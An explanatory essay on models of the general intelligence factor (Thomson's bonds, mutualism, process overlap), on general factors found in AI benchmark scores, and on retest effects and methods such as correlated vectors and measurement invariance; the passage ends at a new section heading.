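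Thomson and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys. Spearman had argued that a general factor makes the columns of a correlation table proportional to one another, and he measured this with a statistic that equals 1 when the proportionality is perfect. The four pairs of columns that met his standard for inclusion averaged 1.04. His correction for chance error can push the figure slightly above 1. Anyone who did not know that the numbers came from dice would have counted them as more evidence for *g*.

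Thomson had chosen the overlaps deliberately, and he warned readers not to conclude that general ability does not exist. He had shown only that Spearman's calculation could not distinguish a general factor from a suitable set of overlapping smaller factors.

In later versions he left the overlaps to chance. On this account, the mind has a large pool of small elements called bonds, which might be inherited traits, pieces of information or habits of thought. Each test draws on a random sample of them. People differ on every bond, and a person's strength in one is independent of their strength in another.

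Suppose the pool contains 1,000 bonds and two tests each draw on 600. Any bond in the first test has a 60% chance of also being in the second, so the tests should share about 360. If the bonds count equally, the correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

r = 360 / √(600 × 600) = 0.6

The two tests correlate at 0.6 even though no single ability varies from person to person. If many other tests also drew on 60% of the pool, factor analysis would find a strong *g*, with a loading of about 0.77 on each. This *g* would be close to a person's total strength across all 1,000 bonds.

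Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that a pool of elements that can help with any problem is just general ability divided into parts. The algebra supports him, since 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.6, the same product of loadings that Spearman's model uses. He adds that Thomson never explained how a mind would find the right elements for a problem and combine their work. The division still matters for the question of practice, because a person could improve some elements without changing the rest.

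Jensen and Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, raised objections based on data. Some very narrow tests have high g-loadings, although they should need few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and backwards seem like closely related tasks but correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, whereas losing widely shared bonds should impair abilities generally. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are robust.

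Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived discussion of the bonds model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, concludes that the bonds model and Spearman's model are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Test scores could also correlate because abilities help each other develop. A child with better short-term memory can develop better strategies, which in turn make more efficient use of memory. In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues called this mutualism and modeled it with mathematics from ecology. In some lakes, clean water, varied plants and healthy fish may occur together because each supports the others, without any single factor causing all three.

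Their equation for the growth of one ability is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, such as vocabulary, and dxᵢ/dt is the speed at which it is growing.
- aᵢ is a growth rate. It affects how soon the ability develops but not its final level.
- Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach without help, which van der Maas and colleagues attribute mainly to biological constraints.
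- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. The sum covers all the other abilities.

The first term produces an S-shaped curve that levels off when xᵢ reaches Kᵢ. The second term adds growth in proportion to the level of the other abilities, and so carries xᵢ past its own limit. Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, which happens at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

An adult's level of each ability is therefore its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

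Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, drawing each person's limits for those abilities independently of one another. When they set all the M values to zero, so that abilities did not help each other, the abilities did not correlate. When they set the M values to 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. They then replaced the mutual help with correlated limits, as a common cause would produce. The correlations were again about 0.5, and a single factor fitted.

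The model has some support from studies that follow children over time. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, children with larger vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. The standardised effects of vocabulary on reasoning were 0.33 and 0.45 in the children, compared with 0.20 in an adolescent sample. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* found effects of 0.13 to 0.28 in both directions between ages 7 and 13. These studies were observational, so something else that affects both abilities, such as a stimulating home, could explain part of the pattern.

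Gignac has objected that mutualism should make the correlations build up through childhood, whereas *g* is already stable from about age three. Van der Maas and a colleague published a rebuttal. The 2006 simulations had already shown that slightly stronger mutual help (0.065 instead of 0.05) makes the correlations emerge very early and then stay stable. This answers the objection but makes the model harder to refute. The model's creators suggested that the best way to refute it would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*.

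### Process overlap theory

In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a version of Thomson's idea in which the overlapping parts are known kinds of mental process. Some processes are used for one kind of content, such as spatial or verbal material, while executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing a habitual response, are used for many kinds. Many tests require some executive processes, but no single process is necessary for every question.

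In the version that Conway and colleagues describe, a person has to succeed separately in each domain a question involves. For a spatial puzzle,

P(correct) = P(executive) × P(spatial)

Each probability on the right depends on the person's abilities in that domain and on the difficulty of the question. A strong spatial process can make up for a weak spatial one, but not for an executive failure. Someone with a 0.5 chance of passing the executive part and a 0.6 chance of passing the spatial part solves the puzzle 30% of the time. Even perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 50%.

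Spatial tests therefore correlate most with each other, but they also correlate with verbal tests because the two share executive processes. This pattern reproduces the group factors that Thomson's early model could not explain. In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway accordingly treat IQ as an index, more like an economic index than like temperature. The theory's main gap is that Conway and colleagues do not yet know exactly which executive processes matter or how they relate to one another.

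### What practice on one test should do to the others

Suppose practice raises person B's score on one test by 1.2 standard deviations, as in the first example. The explanations then imply different expected gains on a second test that B has not practised. The figures use the examples above and assume the two tests are otherwise alike.

| Explanation | What practice improves | Gain on the second test |
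|---|---|---|
| Fixed common cause | Skill specific to the test | 0 |
| Thomson's bonds | Bonds that the test uses | 0.72 |
| Mutualism | The limit of one ability | 0.20 |
| Process overlap | Spatial processes | Some if the second test is spatial, none if it is verbal |
| Process overlap | Executive processes | Some on both spatial and verbal tests |

If *g* is a fixed common cause, practice can raise only specific ability, or perhaps a group factor that similar tests share. If practice could raise *g* and B's whole gain came from the rise in *g*, B would also gain 1.2 on every other test with the same *g* loading.

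Each bond that B strengthens has a 60% chance of also being in the second test, so the second test should gain 60% as much as the practised test. This assumes that practice can strengthen bonds, but some may be inherited. It also assumes that B improved bonds from the common pool rather than learning a trick that works only on the practised test.

Under mutualism, the equation for the final levels shows that with 16 abilities and every M at 0.05, raising one limit by 1 raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19, a sixth as much. A gain of 1.2 in the practised ability would therefore raise each of the others by 0.20. The abilities correlate at about 0.5, much more than a sixth, because differences in all 16 limits contribute to the correlation, whereas practice changes only one limit. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to how far a gain will spread. An experiment would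 need about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.20.

Practice might also raise B's current level without changing the limit. The model's final levels depend only on K and M, so after B stopped practising, the ability would gradually return to its old level and the other gains would disappear.

The effect of training also depends on which ability is trained. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated one ability that strongly helped all the others and, in a separate run, one that received strong help from all the others. In each run, that ability had the highest *g*-loading. Training it would improve many other abilities in the first run but hardly any in the second, so even a very high *g*-loading does not show that training an ability will improve the rest. The researchers warned that training working memory or processing speed might not raise general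 intelligence, although both correlate highly with *g*.

To illustrate process overlap, suppose B has a 0.5 chance of passing the executive part of a spatial or verbal puzzle and a 0.6 chance of passing the other part. B then solves 30% of each kind. If practice on spatial puzzles raises the chance on the spatial part from 0.6 to 0.9, B solves 45% of the spatial puzzles and still 30% of the verbal ones. If it instead raises the chance on the executive part from 0.5 to 0.75, B solves 45% of both kinds. The spatial score is the same in both cases, so only the verbal score shows which processes improved.

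Experiments that train one skill and test others can therefore narrow the possibilities, but finding no gain on the other tests would not prove that a fixed common cause exists. The same result would follow from Thomson's model if B had learned only a trick, or from mutualism if the two abilities did not affect each other. A small gain on very different tests would be harder to reconcile with a fixed cause, provided the experimenters had ruled out greater confidence and familiarity with being tested as explanations.

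### Differences between people and change within a person

All these correlations compare people with one another. This can mislead, because two scores that correlate positively across people can still move in opposite directions for one person over time. Across a school, for example, pupils who are good at French tend to be good at mathematics. But if a pupil with two hours to study each evening spends more of that time on French one month, less is left for mathematics, and the mathematics mark may fall as the French mark rises.

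A factor can also describe differences between people without being a mechanism inside any of them. How much someone has practised chess helps explain why they play better than others, but not how they choose a move. In the mutualism simulations, three people may get the same high *g* score for different reasons. One may have exceptionally high limits for memory, another may have exceptionally high limits for language, and the third may simply have no low limits.

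Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argued that a factor can be a cause in a restricted sense. On their view, differences in *g* might cause differences in scores between people, although *g* plays no causal role within any one person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied that if *g* is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the person. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, said this reply made clear how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

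Researchers can study this directly by giving the same people several tests on many days and correlating each person's results across the days. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, found that test results correlate differently within one person over time than they do across people. Daily fluctuations differ from the lasting effects of months of practice, but the finding is a reason not to assume that either pattern can be inferred from the other.

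This applies to person B, because practice produces a change within one person. If B's score rises by 1.2, a psychologist cannot use the test's g-loading of 0.8 to estimate how much B's *g* has risen, because the loading describes how people in the original group differed from one another.

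## Correlations between the benchmark scores of AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They usually find a strong general factor, often stronger than the one in people. But models differ from one another in ways that people do not, and several of those differences could produce a general factor even if the models had no general ability to learn.

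### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, which Burnell and colleagues interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The correlations between these factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could underlie all three.

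A sample of 29 models is very small for this method. The factor model scored 0.70 on one standard measure of fit, and psychologists usually want at least 0.90. The reasoning factor also depended heavily on two versions of a single OpenAI model, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, while the next-best model scored 1.0. A second statistical method produced much the same factors, but it used the same 29 models.

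The study found a hint that training can improve some abilities while weakening others. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning a model to follow instructions and answer questions, correlated 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with language modelling.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covers far more models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and discarded near-duplicates until 591 remained. The average correlation between scores on the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, and a mathematics test had the highest loading on it (0.96).

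Ilić and Gignac also expected four narrower factors, modelled on human abilities, but that version of the analysis failed. They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. None of the tests measured spatial ability, memory or speed, and nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A model that handles the multiple-choice format badly would do poorly on all nine, so part of the general factor may be skill at multiple-choice tests. Ilić and Gignac call the general factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects achievement or intelligence, which Gignac helped define as success at novel goals.

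Later work has repeated the main finding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, these correlations show good convergent validity. Discriminant validity is rather poor, because a coding score predicts a mathematics score almost as well as it predicts another coding score.

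### One component with 90% of the variance

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five benchmarks in a core set:

- MMLU
- GSM8K, the grade-school word problems
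- MATH, which uses competition problems
- HumanEval, a programming test
- GPQA Diamond, which asks PhD-level science questions

Among these 19 models, one component accounted for 90% of the variance in benchmark scores. Krakauer calls this component G and compares its share with the 40 to 60% typical of *g* in people.

That comparison flatters the models a little. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Unlike factor analysis, it does not set aside the part of each score that is specific to one test. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

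share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Five unrelated tests would therefore give 20%, and five tests that correlated as strongly as human tests do would give 56 to 60%. The models' 90% is still much higher and corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88.

### What is left after removing G

Krakauer then subtracted G from the scores and correlated the remainders. Two pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated: MATH with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). Krakauer describes the first pair as reasoning and the second as step-by-step execution. Benchmarks from different pairs had strongly negative correlations, such as −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, and MMLU belonged to neither pair. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that G hides a set of specialisations, with trade-offs between abilities.

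The negative average is not evidence for this, because the subtraction itself produces it. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in G, so G is almost a plain average. Taking it away leaves each model's strengths and weaknesses relative to its own average, and these have to add up to about zero. Suppose the five remainders have the same variance *v* and an average covariance *c*. Their sum never varies, so

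5v + 20c = 0

which makes *c* equal to −v/4 and the average correlation −0.25. Five benchmarks with nothing in common except G would give the same result.

The two pairs are more interesting, since 0.59 and 0.53 are far above −0.25. But these correlations describe the last 10% of the variance in 19 models, and the one between MATH and GPQA Diamond was unstable. The remainders for that pair correlated at 0.92 among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but at only 0.13 among those released in the following six months. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond stayed at about −0.75 in both periods, so the contrast between those two benchmarks may be real.

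### What rises and falls

The models' scores on G kept rising with release date throughout the period. The title refers to the share of variance that G accounts for, not to the models' abilities. This share measures how well a single number describes the differences between models.

On the five core benchmarks, that share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% for those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all relied on larger models and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Developers then began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before answering or to use tools such as code interpreters.

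This is plausible, but each of the two percentages comes from only seven models. The evidence for the earlier rise is weaker still, because it depends on the first component's 79% share on four of the benchmarks among three models released before March 2023. Three models can differ in only two independent ways, so that share had to be at least half. Krakauer also reports 64% for the four latest models, and says that this group is too small for a statistical test.

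A fall from 92% to 77% could also happen without specialisation. Correlations shrink when test-takers become more alike, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than among the general public. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ. Krakauer argues that release dates within each period are too close together for the time trend to matter, but the range of ability could still have narrowed.

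### Release date

In a group of children aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date affects correlations between AI benchmark scores in the same way, but to an extreme degree. Almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

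Krakauer checked how much of G came from this trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date alone explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. With the trend removed, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

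So G reflects more than the improvement of models over time. The check leaves in some of that trend, because progress on a benchmark usually slows as scores approach 100%, and a straight line doesn't fit that slowdown. It also doesn't remove differences between models of the same age. For example, if a developer releases a large model and a small one on the same day, the large one will probably score higher on all five benchmarks.

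### Model size

The largest model that Burnell and colleagues studied had 530 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as the smallest, which had 0.41 billion. Adult human brains vary far less in size. Larger models generally do better, and scaling laws predict performance from a model's size, training data and computing power. A general factor might therefore be little more than an indirect measure of size.

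*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines this possibility with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. The scores come from 19 groups of questions in a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, with tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities" model that combines factor analysis with scaling laws:

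capability = w × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × capability + error

An ordinary factor model has only the second line. The thesis also replaces the usual straight-line relationship between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, because a multiple-choice score starts at the level of guessing and cannot go above 100%.

The ordinary model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. The structured model produced three sizeable factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The thesis concludes that the dominant factor was an illusory proxy for the AI models' size, and that the "artificial general ability" found by Ilić and Gignac probably was too.

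The thesis's own results do not support so strong a conclusion. It also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The curve therefore split the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. Separately, removing the effect of size from the scores reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the correlation between human tests.

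The thesis also tested how well each method predicts scores on an unseen task. It hid one task at a time, fitted the prediction to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and predicted the other 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.56 and were worse than both on all 19 tasks. A model's results on other tests evidently contain much information that its size does not.

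In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 40% of the variation in scores on the same leaderboard was linked to model size. Of the six arrangements of factors they compared, the best at predicting held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. Its average error was 0.21. An arrangement with only the six separate factors was almost as accurate, at 0.22, but reproduced the correlations less well. Size is clearly a large part of the general factor, but parameter count is a crude measure of how much training a model has had. Some of what remains of the factor after removing size may come from more or better training data.

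### Model families and shared training

Hardy and colleagues point out that many of the 4,000 models on a leaderboard are fine-tuned copies of a few base models, blends of existing models, or versions that store the parameters less precisely to save memory. The models are therefore not independent cases, much as 4,000 people from a few dozen families would not be in a psychology study. The large sample makes the percentages look more precise than they are, and the biggest families have an outsized influence on the result. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of their models to reduce this problem, and the results hardly changed. But their last and largest round of removals relied on similar names and equal parameter counts, so it would miss related models with different names.

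Even models from competing companies learn from overlapping internet text, and their developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations for a dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own training, but developers pay for all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

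Differences in training alone could produce a general factor. Suppose five skills are otherwise unrelated and every developer trains for all five, but some spend far more than others, and spending accounts for 71% of the variance in each skill. Any two skills then correlate at 0.71, and the first component accounts for 77% of the variance, the same figures that Krakauer found after removing the effect of release date. Similarly, if every job applicant had practised for every test, but some for a month and others for a year, practice alone could produce a general factor in their scores.

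Epoch AI did find a small sign of the contingent world. In its data, the first component accounted for about half the variance. The second, barely distinguishable from noise, was higher for models that did well on tasks that involve operating a computer but poorly on images and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on making Claude good at computer-based work but had not put similar effort into mathematics, where Claude was unexceptional. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence, and the component is based on models released up to 2025.

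Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for and check whether scores on it still correlate with the general component. Outsiders can rarely be sure that a benchmark meets this condition, but they can remove some of the differences in preparation by giving several models the same extra practice before comparing them.

### What the factor says about one model

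Like a person's *g*, a model's G is a position within a group, so a model tested on its own has no G. Krakauer gives GPT-4 a score of 58 on a scale where Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, has 0 and o1-preview, the strongest, has 100. Adding a model stronger than o1-preview to the sample would lower GPT-4's score even if GPT-4 itself did not change.

Like *g*, the score is useful for prediction regardless of what causes it. Someone who knows a model's scores on four popular benchmarks can make a good guess at its score on a fifth, if the model resembles those in the sample and the fifth benchmark resembles the other four.

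A high score is poor evidence of an ability to learn, because heavy training on the kinds of question in all five benchmarks would also produce one. The loadings also don't show how further training has changed a model, just as they didn't for person B. If fine-tuning on mathematics problems raises a model's MATH score by 20 points, its performance on science questions may not have improved at all.

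Models can also have large gaps in ability that their general standing doesn't show. Haznitrama and colleagues had models play a memory game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. People did about equally well with images and with text.

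## Experiments in which people practise the test itself

The most direct way to find out how practice affects a test-taker is to give them the same test twice and compare the scores. Correlations between tests are little help here. Scores usually rise the second time, even if nobody has taught the test-takers anything in between. Psychologists call this rise the retest effect.

### How much scores rise

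*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies with 134,436 participants and estimated the average retest effect at 0.26 standard deviations. That is about 4 points on an IQ scale, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. People gained more if they took the identical test again, or if they had coaching as well as practice.

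Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, report average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 when people retake an identical form and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate form, which asks different questions of the same kind. People presumably gain more on identical forms partly because they remember particular answers. But when the new questions differ only superficially from the old ones, people often gain almost as much as they would on the identical test. Gains are larger when the second test comes soon after the first, but they are still noticeable after several years.

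Score gains from retaking a test soon level off. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) examined up to four sittings in 122 studies and found no further rise in scores after the third. Speed may be an exception, as *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) found that people were still getting faster at the fourth sitting.

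Results from single studies can differ widely from these averages. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people three times. Overall scores rose by about 10 IQ points at each retest, with the largest gains on memory tasks and the smallest on creativity. Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, gave 255 students 24 tests twice, two weeks apart, and 14 of the tests showed no significant change. Scores on Raven's matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern, fell by 0.45 standard deviations. The students did about ten hours of testing in all, and Robison and colleagues note that scores can drop when people lose motivation.

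### Three causes of a gain

In *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007) sorted the possible causes of higher scores on a retest into three groups. Taking the test may improve the ability it measures. The first sitting may remove something that was holding people back, such as anxiety or confusion about the rules. Or people may learn skills that help only on that test, such as ruling out wrong multiple-choice answers without solving the problem.

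The cause of a higher retest score determines which score an examiner should trust. Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019) explain in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects in Cognitive Ability* that growth in ability leaves the test as valid as before. The second score is the better measure if people have only become calmer, but the worse one if they have learned tricks.

Jendryczko and colleagues tested whether anxiety lowers test scores. Anxious people tend to score lower, which could be because worry uses up attention they need for the test or because people who do badly on tests have reason to worry. The score understates their ability only in the first case. The researchers gave people a matrices test seven times and fitted a statistical model that allowed for both explanations. They found signs that worry lowered scores in the first two sessions, though much less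 in the second, and the largest gain came between those two sessions. Scores kept rising until the fourth session. Anxiety can therefore explain some of the early improvement, but not the gain from the third session to the fourth.

*Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* (Fehringer, 2023) provides more direct evidence of test-specific skill. Fehringer tracked the eye movements of 141 people during a single spatial test. Questions at the same level of difficulty looked different but called for the same strategy, and no question appeared twice, so nobody could gain by remembering an answer. Accuracy still improved from the first question to the last within each level. People learned to look at the parts of the picture that mattered. They also became faster and more confident, which suggests that they were getting used to the material.

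Sommer and Arendasy favour a similar explanation, strategy refinement, in which people learn which strategy suits each kind of question, mainly from questions easy enough to leave them some attention to spare. If so, abler people should gain more, because they find more of the test easy. An adaptive test, which typically gives each person questions they have about an even chance of solving, should reduce this advantage, and there is some evidence that it does. It is less clear that abler people generally gain more, since Pallentin and colleagues found that overall scores rose at much the same rate wherever people had started.

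Real growth in ability is the hardest of the three causes to establish. Scharfen, Blum and Holling thought it implausible as a full explanation, because retesting has often changed a test's validity, which growth alone would not do. A few hours of testing also adds very little exercise for an ability that people use every day. Growth could still make a small contribution.

### The method of correlated vectors

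If practice raises *g*, people should gain most on the tests with the highest g-loadings. Researchers can check this with the method of correlated vectors, which Arthur Jensen devised and first used to compare groups of people. They list each test's g-loading and its average gain on retesting, in standard deviations, then correlate the two lists.

Suppose four tests have g-loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and people gain 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 on them. Each gain is 0.9 minus the loading, so the correlation between loadings and gains is −1.

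Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, reported the same pattern in real data. They collected 64 studies in which a total of 26,990 people took an established set of tests twice, with no coaching in between. They corrected the correlations between *g* loadings and score gains for five sources of distortion, including small samples, unreliable estimates of the loadings and gains, and too narrow a range of loadings, and got −1.06. No correlation can be lower than −1, so the corrections probably overshot a little. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues read the result as −1.00 and concluded that the gains contained no *g*.

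Their data are good evidence that people gain most on the least *g*-loaded tests. But the conclusion about *g* does not follow, as the four invented tests show. If *g* had risen by 0.1 standard deviations, each score would have risen by 0.1 times the test's loading, and test-specific skill could account for the rest of the gain.

| g-loading | Total gain | Gain from *g* | Gain from specific skill |
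|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

The total gains and the correlation of −1 are the same as before. The method uses only the correlation between the total gains and the loadings, and many combinations of *g* and specific skill give the same totals.

Practice that raised *s* equally on every test, whatever the test's g-loading, would also produce a strongly negative correlation between gains and g-loadings. In Spearman's equation, a test with a high weight on *g* has a low weight on *s*. The weights on *s* for these four tests are 0.60, 0.71, 0.87 and 0.92. If one sitting raised everyone's *s* by 0.5 on every test, the gains would be 0.30, 0.36, 0.43 and 0.46, which correlate with the loadings at −0.99. If *g* rose by 0.3 at the same time, the correlation would still be −0.88. A researcher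 using this method could therefore easily miss a rise of 4.5 IQ points in *g*, which would be a very large gain from one sitting.

The sizes of the gains are more informative than the correlation. If practice never makes specific skill worse, *g* in the table cannot have risen by more than 0.125, because a larger rise would have raised the score on the first test by more than 0.1. Small gains on highly g-loaded tests are therefore evidence that *g* rose little, if at all.

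The method can also fail in the opposite direction. Ashton and Lee, quoted in *Method of correlated vectors demolished* (2005), point out that something can be very strongly related to *g* and still produce a correlation of zero. Dolan, Roorda and Wicherts (2004), in *Two failures of Spearman’s hypothesis*, object that researchers using the method never test whether a model containing *g* fits the data, or fits better than a rival model.

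### Latent-variable models and measurement invariance

Dolan and colleagues recommend fitting an explicit model instead. A latent variable is a quantity, such as *g*, that researchers infer from several scores because they cannot observe it directly. In a simple version of the model, each test has its own equation:

score = intercept + loading × *g* + specific part

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose *g* is zero, which here means average for the group at the first sitting. The specific part varies between people around an average of zero, so if practice gives everyone the same extra skill at a test, the intercept rises.

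Measurement invariance means that a test relates to *g* in the same way in two groups or on two occasions. In the strict form that Dolan and colleagues describe, the loadings, the intercepts and the variances of the specific parts must all stay the same. A weaker form lets the variances change. In either form, two people with the same *g* have the same expected score regardless of group or sitting, so any difference in average scores must come from a difference in *g*.

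For retesting, invariance would make every gain equal to the test's loading times the rise in *g*. Dividing each gain in the example by its loading gives the rise in *g* that each test would imply:

- 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125
- 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29
- 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80
- 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25

No single rise in *g* fits all four tests, so at least three of the intercepts must have changed. With real data, a researcher fits one model that keeps the intercepts equal and another that lets them change, then checks whether the first fits clearly worse. If it does, something other than *g* has raised the scores.

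Estrada and colleagues (2015), in *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes in tests’ scores*, applied this kind of model to several groups of people over time. They found that the ability underlying the tests could not account for the changes in scores. This is better evidence than a correlation between gains and loadings, because the model could have fit the data but did not. The result agrees with te Nijenhuis and colleagues' conclusion that a rise in *g* does not explain the gains, but it does not imply that *g* stayed exactly the same.

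Even this method cannot always separate a change in *g* from changes in specific skill. If all four intercepts in the example can change, the model has five unknowns (four changes in intercept and one in *g*) and only four gains to estimate them from. The researcher has to assume that practice did not change at least one intercept, and the estimated change in *g* depends on which one. Assuming that the first test's intercept stayed the same gives a rise in *g* of 0.125, while assuming that the last test's did gives a rise of 1.25 and a fall in specific skill on the other three tests, which is hard to believe. It would be much safer to make this assumption about a test that nobody had practised, and experiments that train one skill and test others can provide one.

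Invariance of the loadings alone is not evidence about average gains. Robison and colleagues forced the loadings to be equal at both sittings and found that the fit was no worse. The correlations between abilities such as working memory and fluid intelligence were also about the same. But they had first rescaled each test to an average of zero at each sitting, which removed any average gain before the analysis. Their result shows that the tests still distinguished between the students in much the same way, but not whether the students' abilities had grown.

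### Whether retest scores still measure g

Some evidence suggests that tests become less g-loaded with practice. In a 1994 experiment that te Nijenhuis and colleagues cite, nine hours of practice reduced a test's g-loading from 0.46 to 0.39, so the share of the variation in scores that *g* accounted for fell from 21% to 15%. In another experiment, from 1955, people repeated tests of physical coordination, and the g-loadings fell gradually as skill at each task became more important.

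Lievens and colleagues found the same tendency where much more was at stake, among 941 candidates taking an ability test in a real selection process. They compared first and second attempts by the same people, and also compared people on their first attempt with others on their second. First attempts showed no bias, but retest scores reflected *g* less and memory more.

Sommer and Arendasy cite several studies in which, by contrast, retesting did not change how the tests related to *g* or make particular questions unexpectedly easy for people who had practised. The gains still did not spread to broader abilities. These findings are compatible if a test measures a narrow ability, such as skill at matrix puzzles, that depends partly on *g*. Practice can then raise the narrow ability without changing how well each question measures it.

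Whether the loading falls also depends on how evenly people gain. Take the test from the first example, with x = 0.8g + 0.6s. If practice adds exactly 0.4 to everyone's score, the ranking does not change and the loading is still 0.8. Now suppose practice adds 0.4 on average, but the gains vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.5, unrelated to *g* or *s*. The variance of the scores rises from 1 to 1.25, and the loading falls to

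0.8 / √1.25 = 0.72

Volunteers who all sit the same sessions may be close to the first case. Candidates for a job or a university place are probably closer to the second, because some will have prepared for months and others not at all. Memorised questions could add to the problem. Sommer and Arendasy note that when test-takers share questions, scores may correlate more strongly with long-term memory, which is the shift Lievens and colleagues saw.

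### Whether retest scores still predict performance

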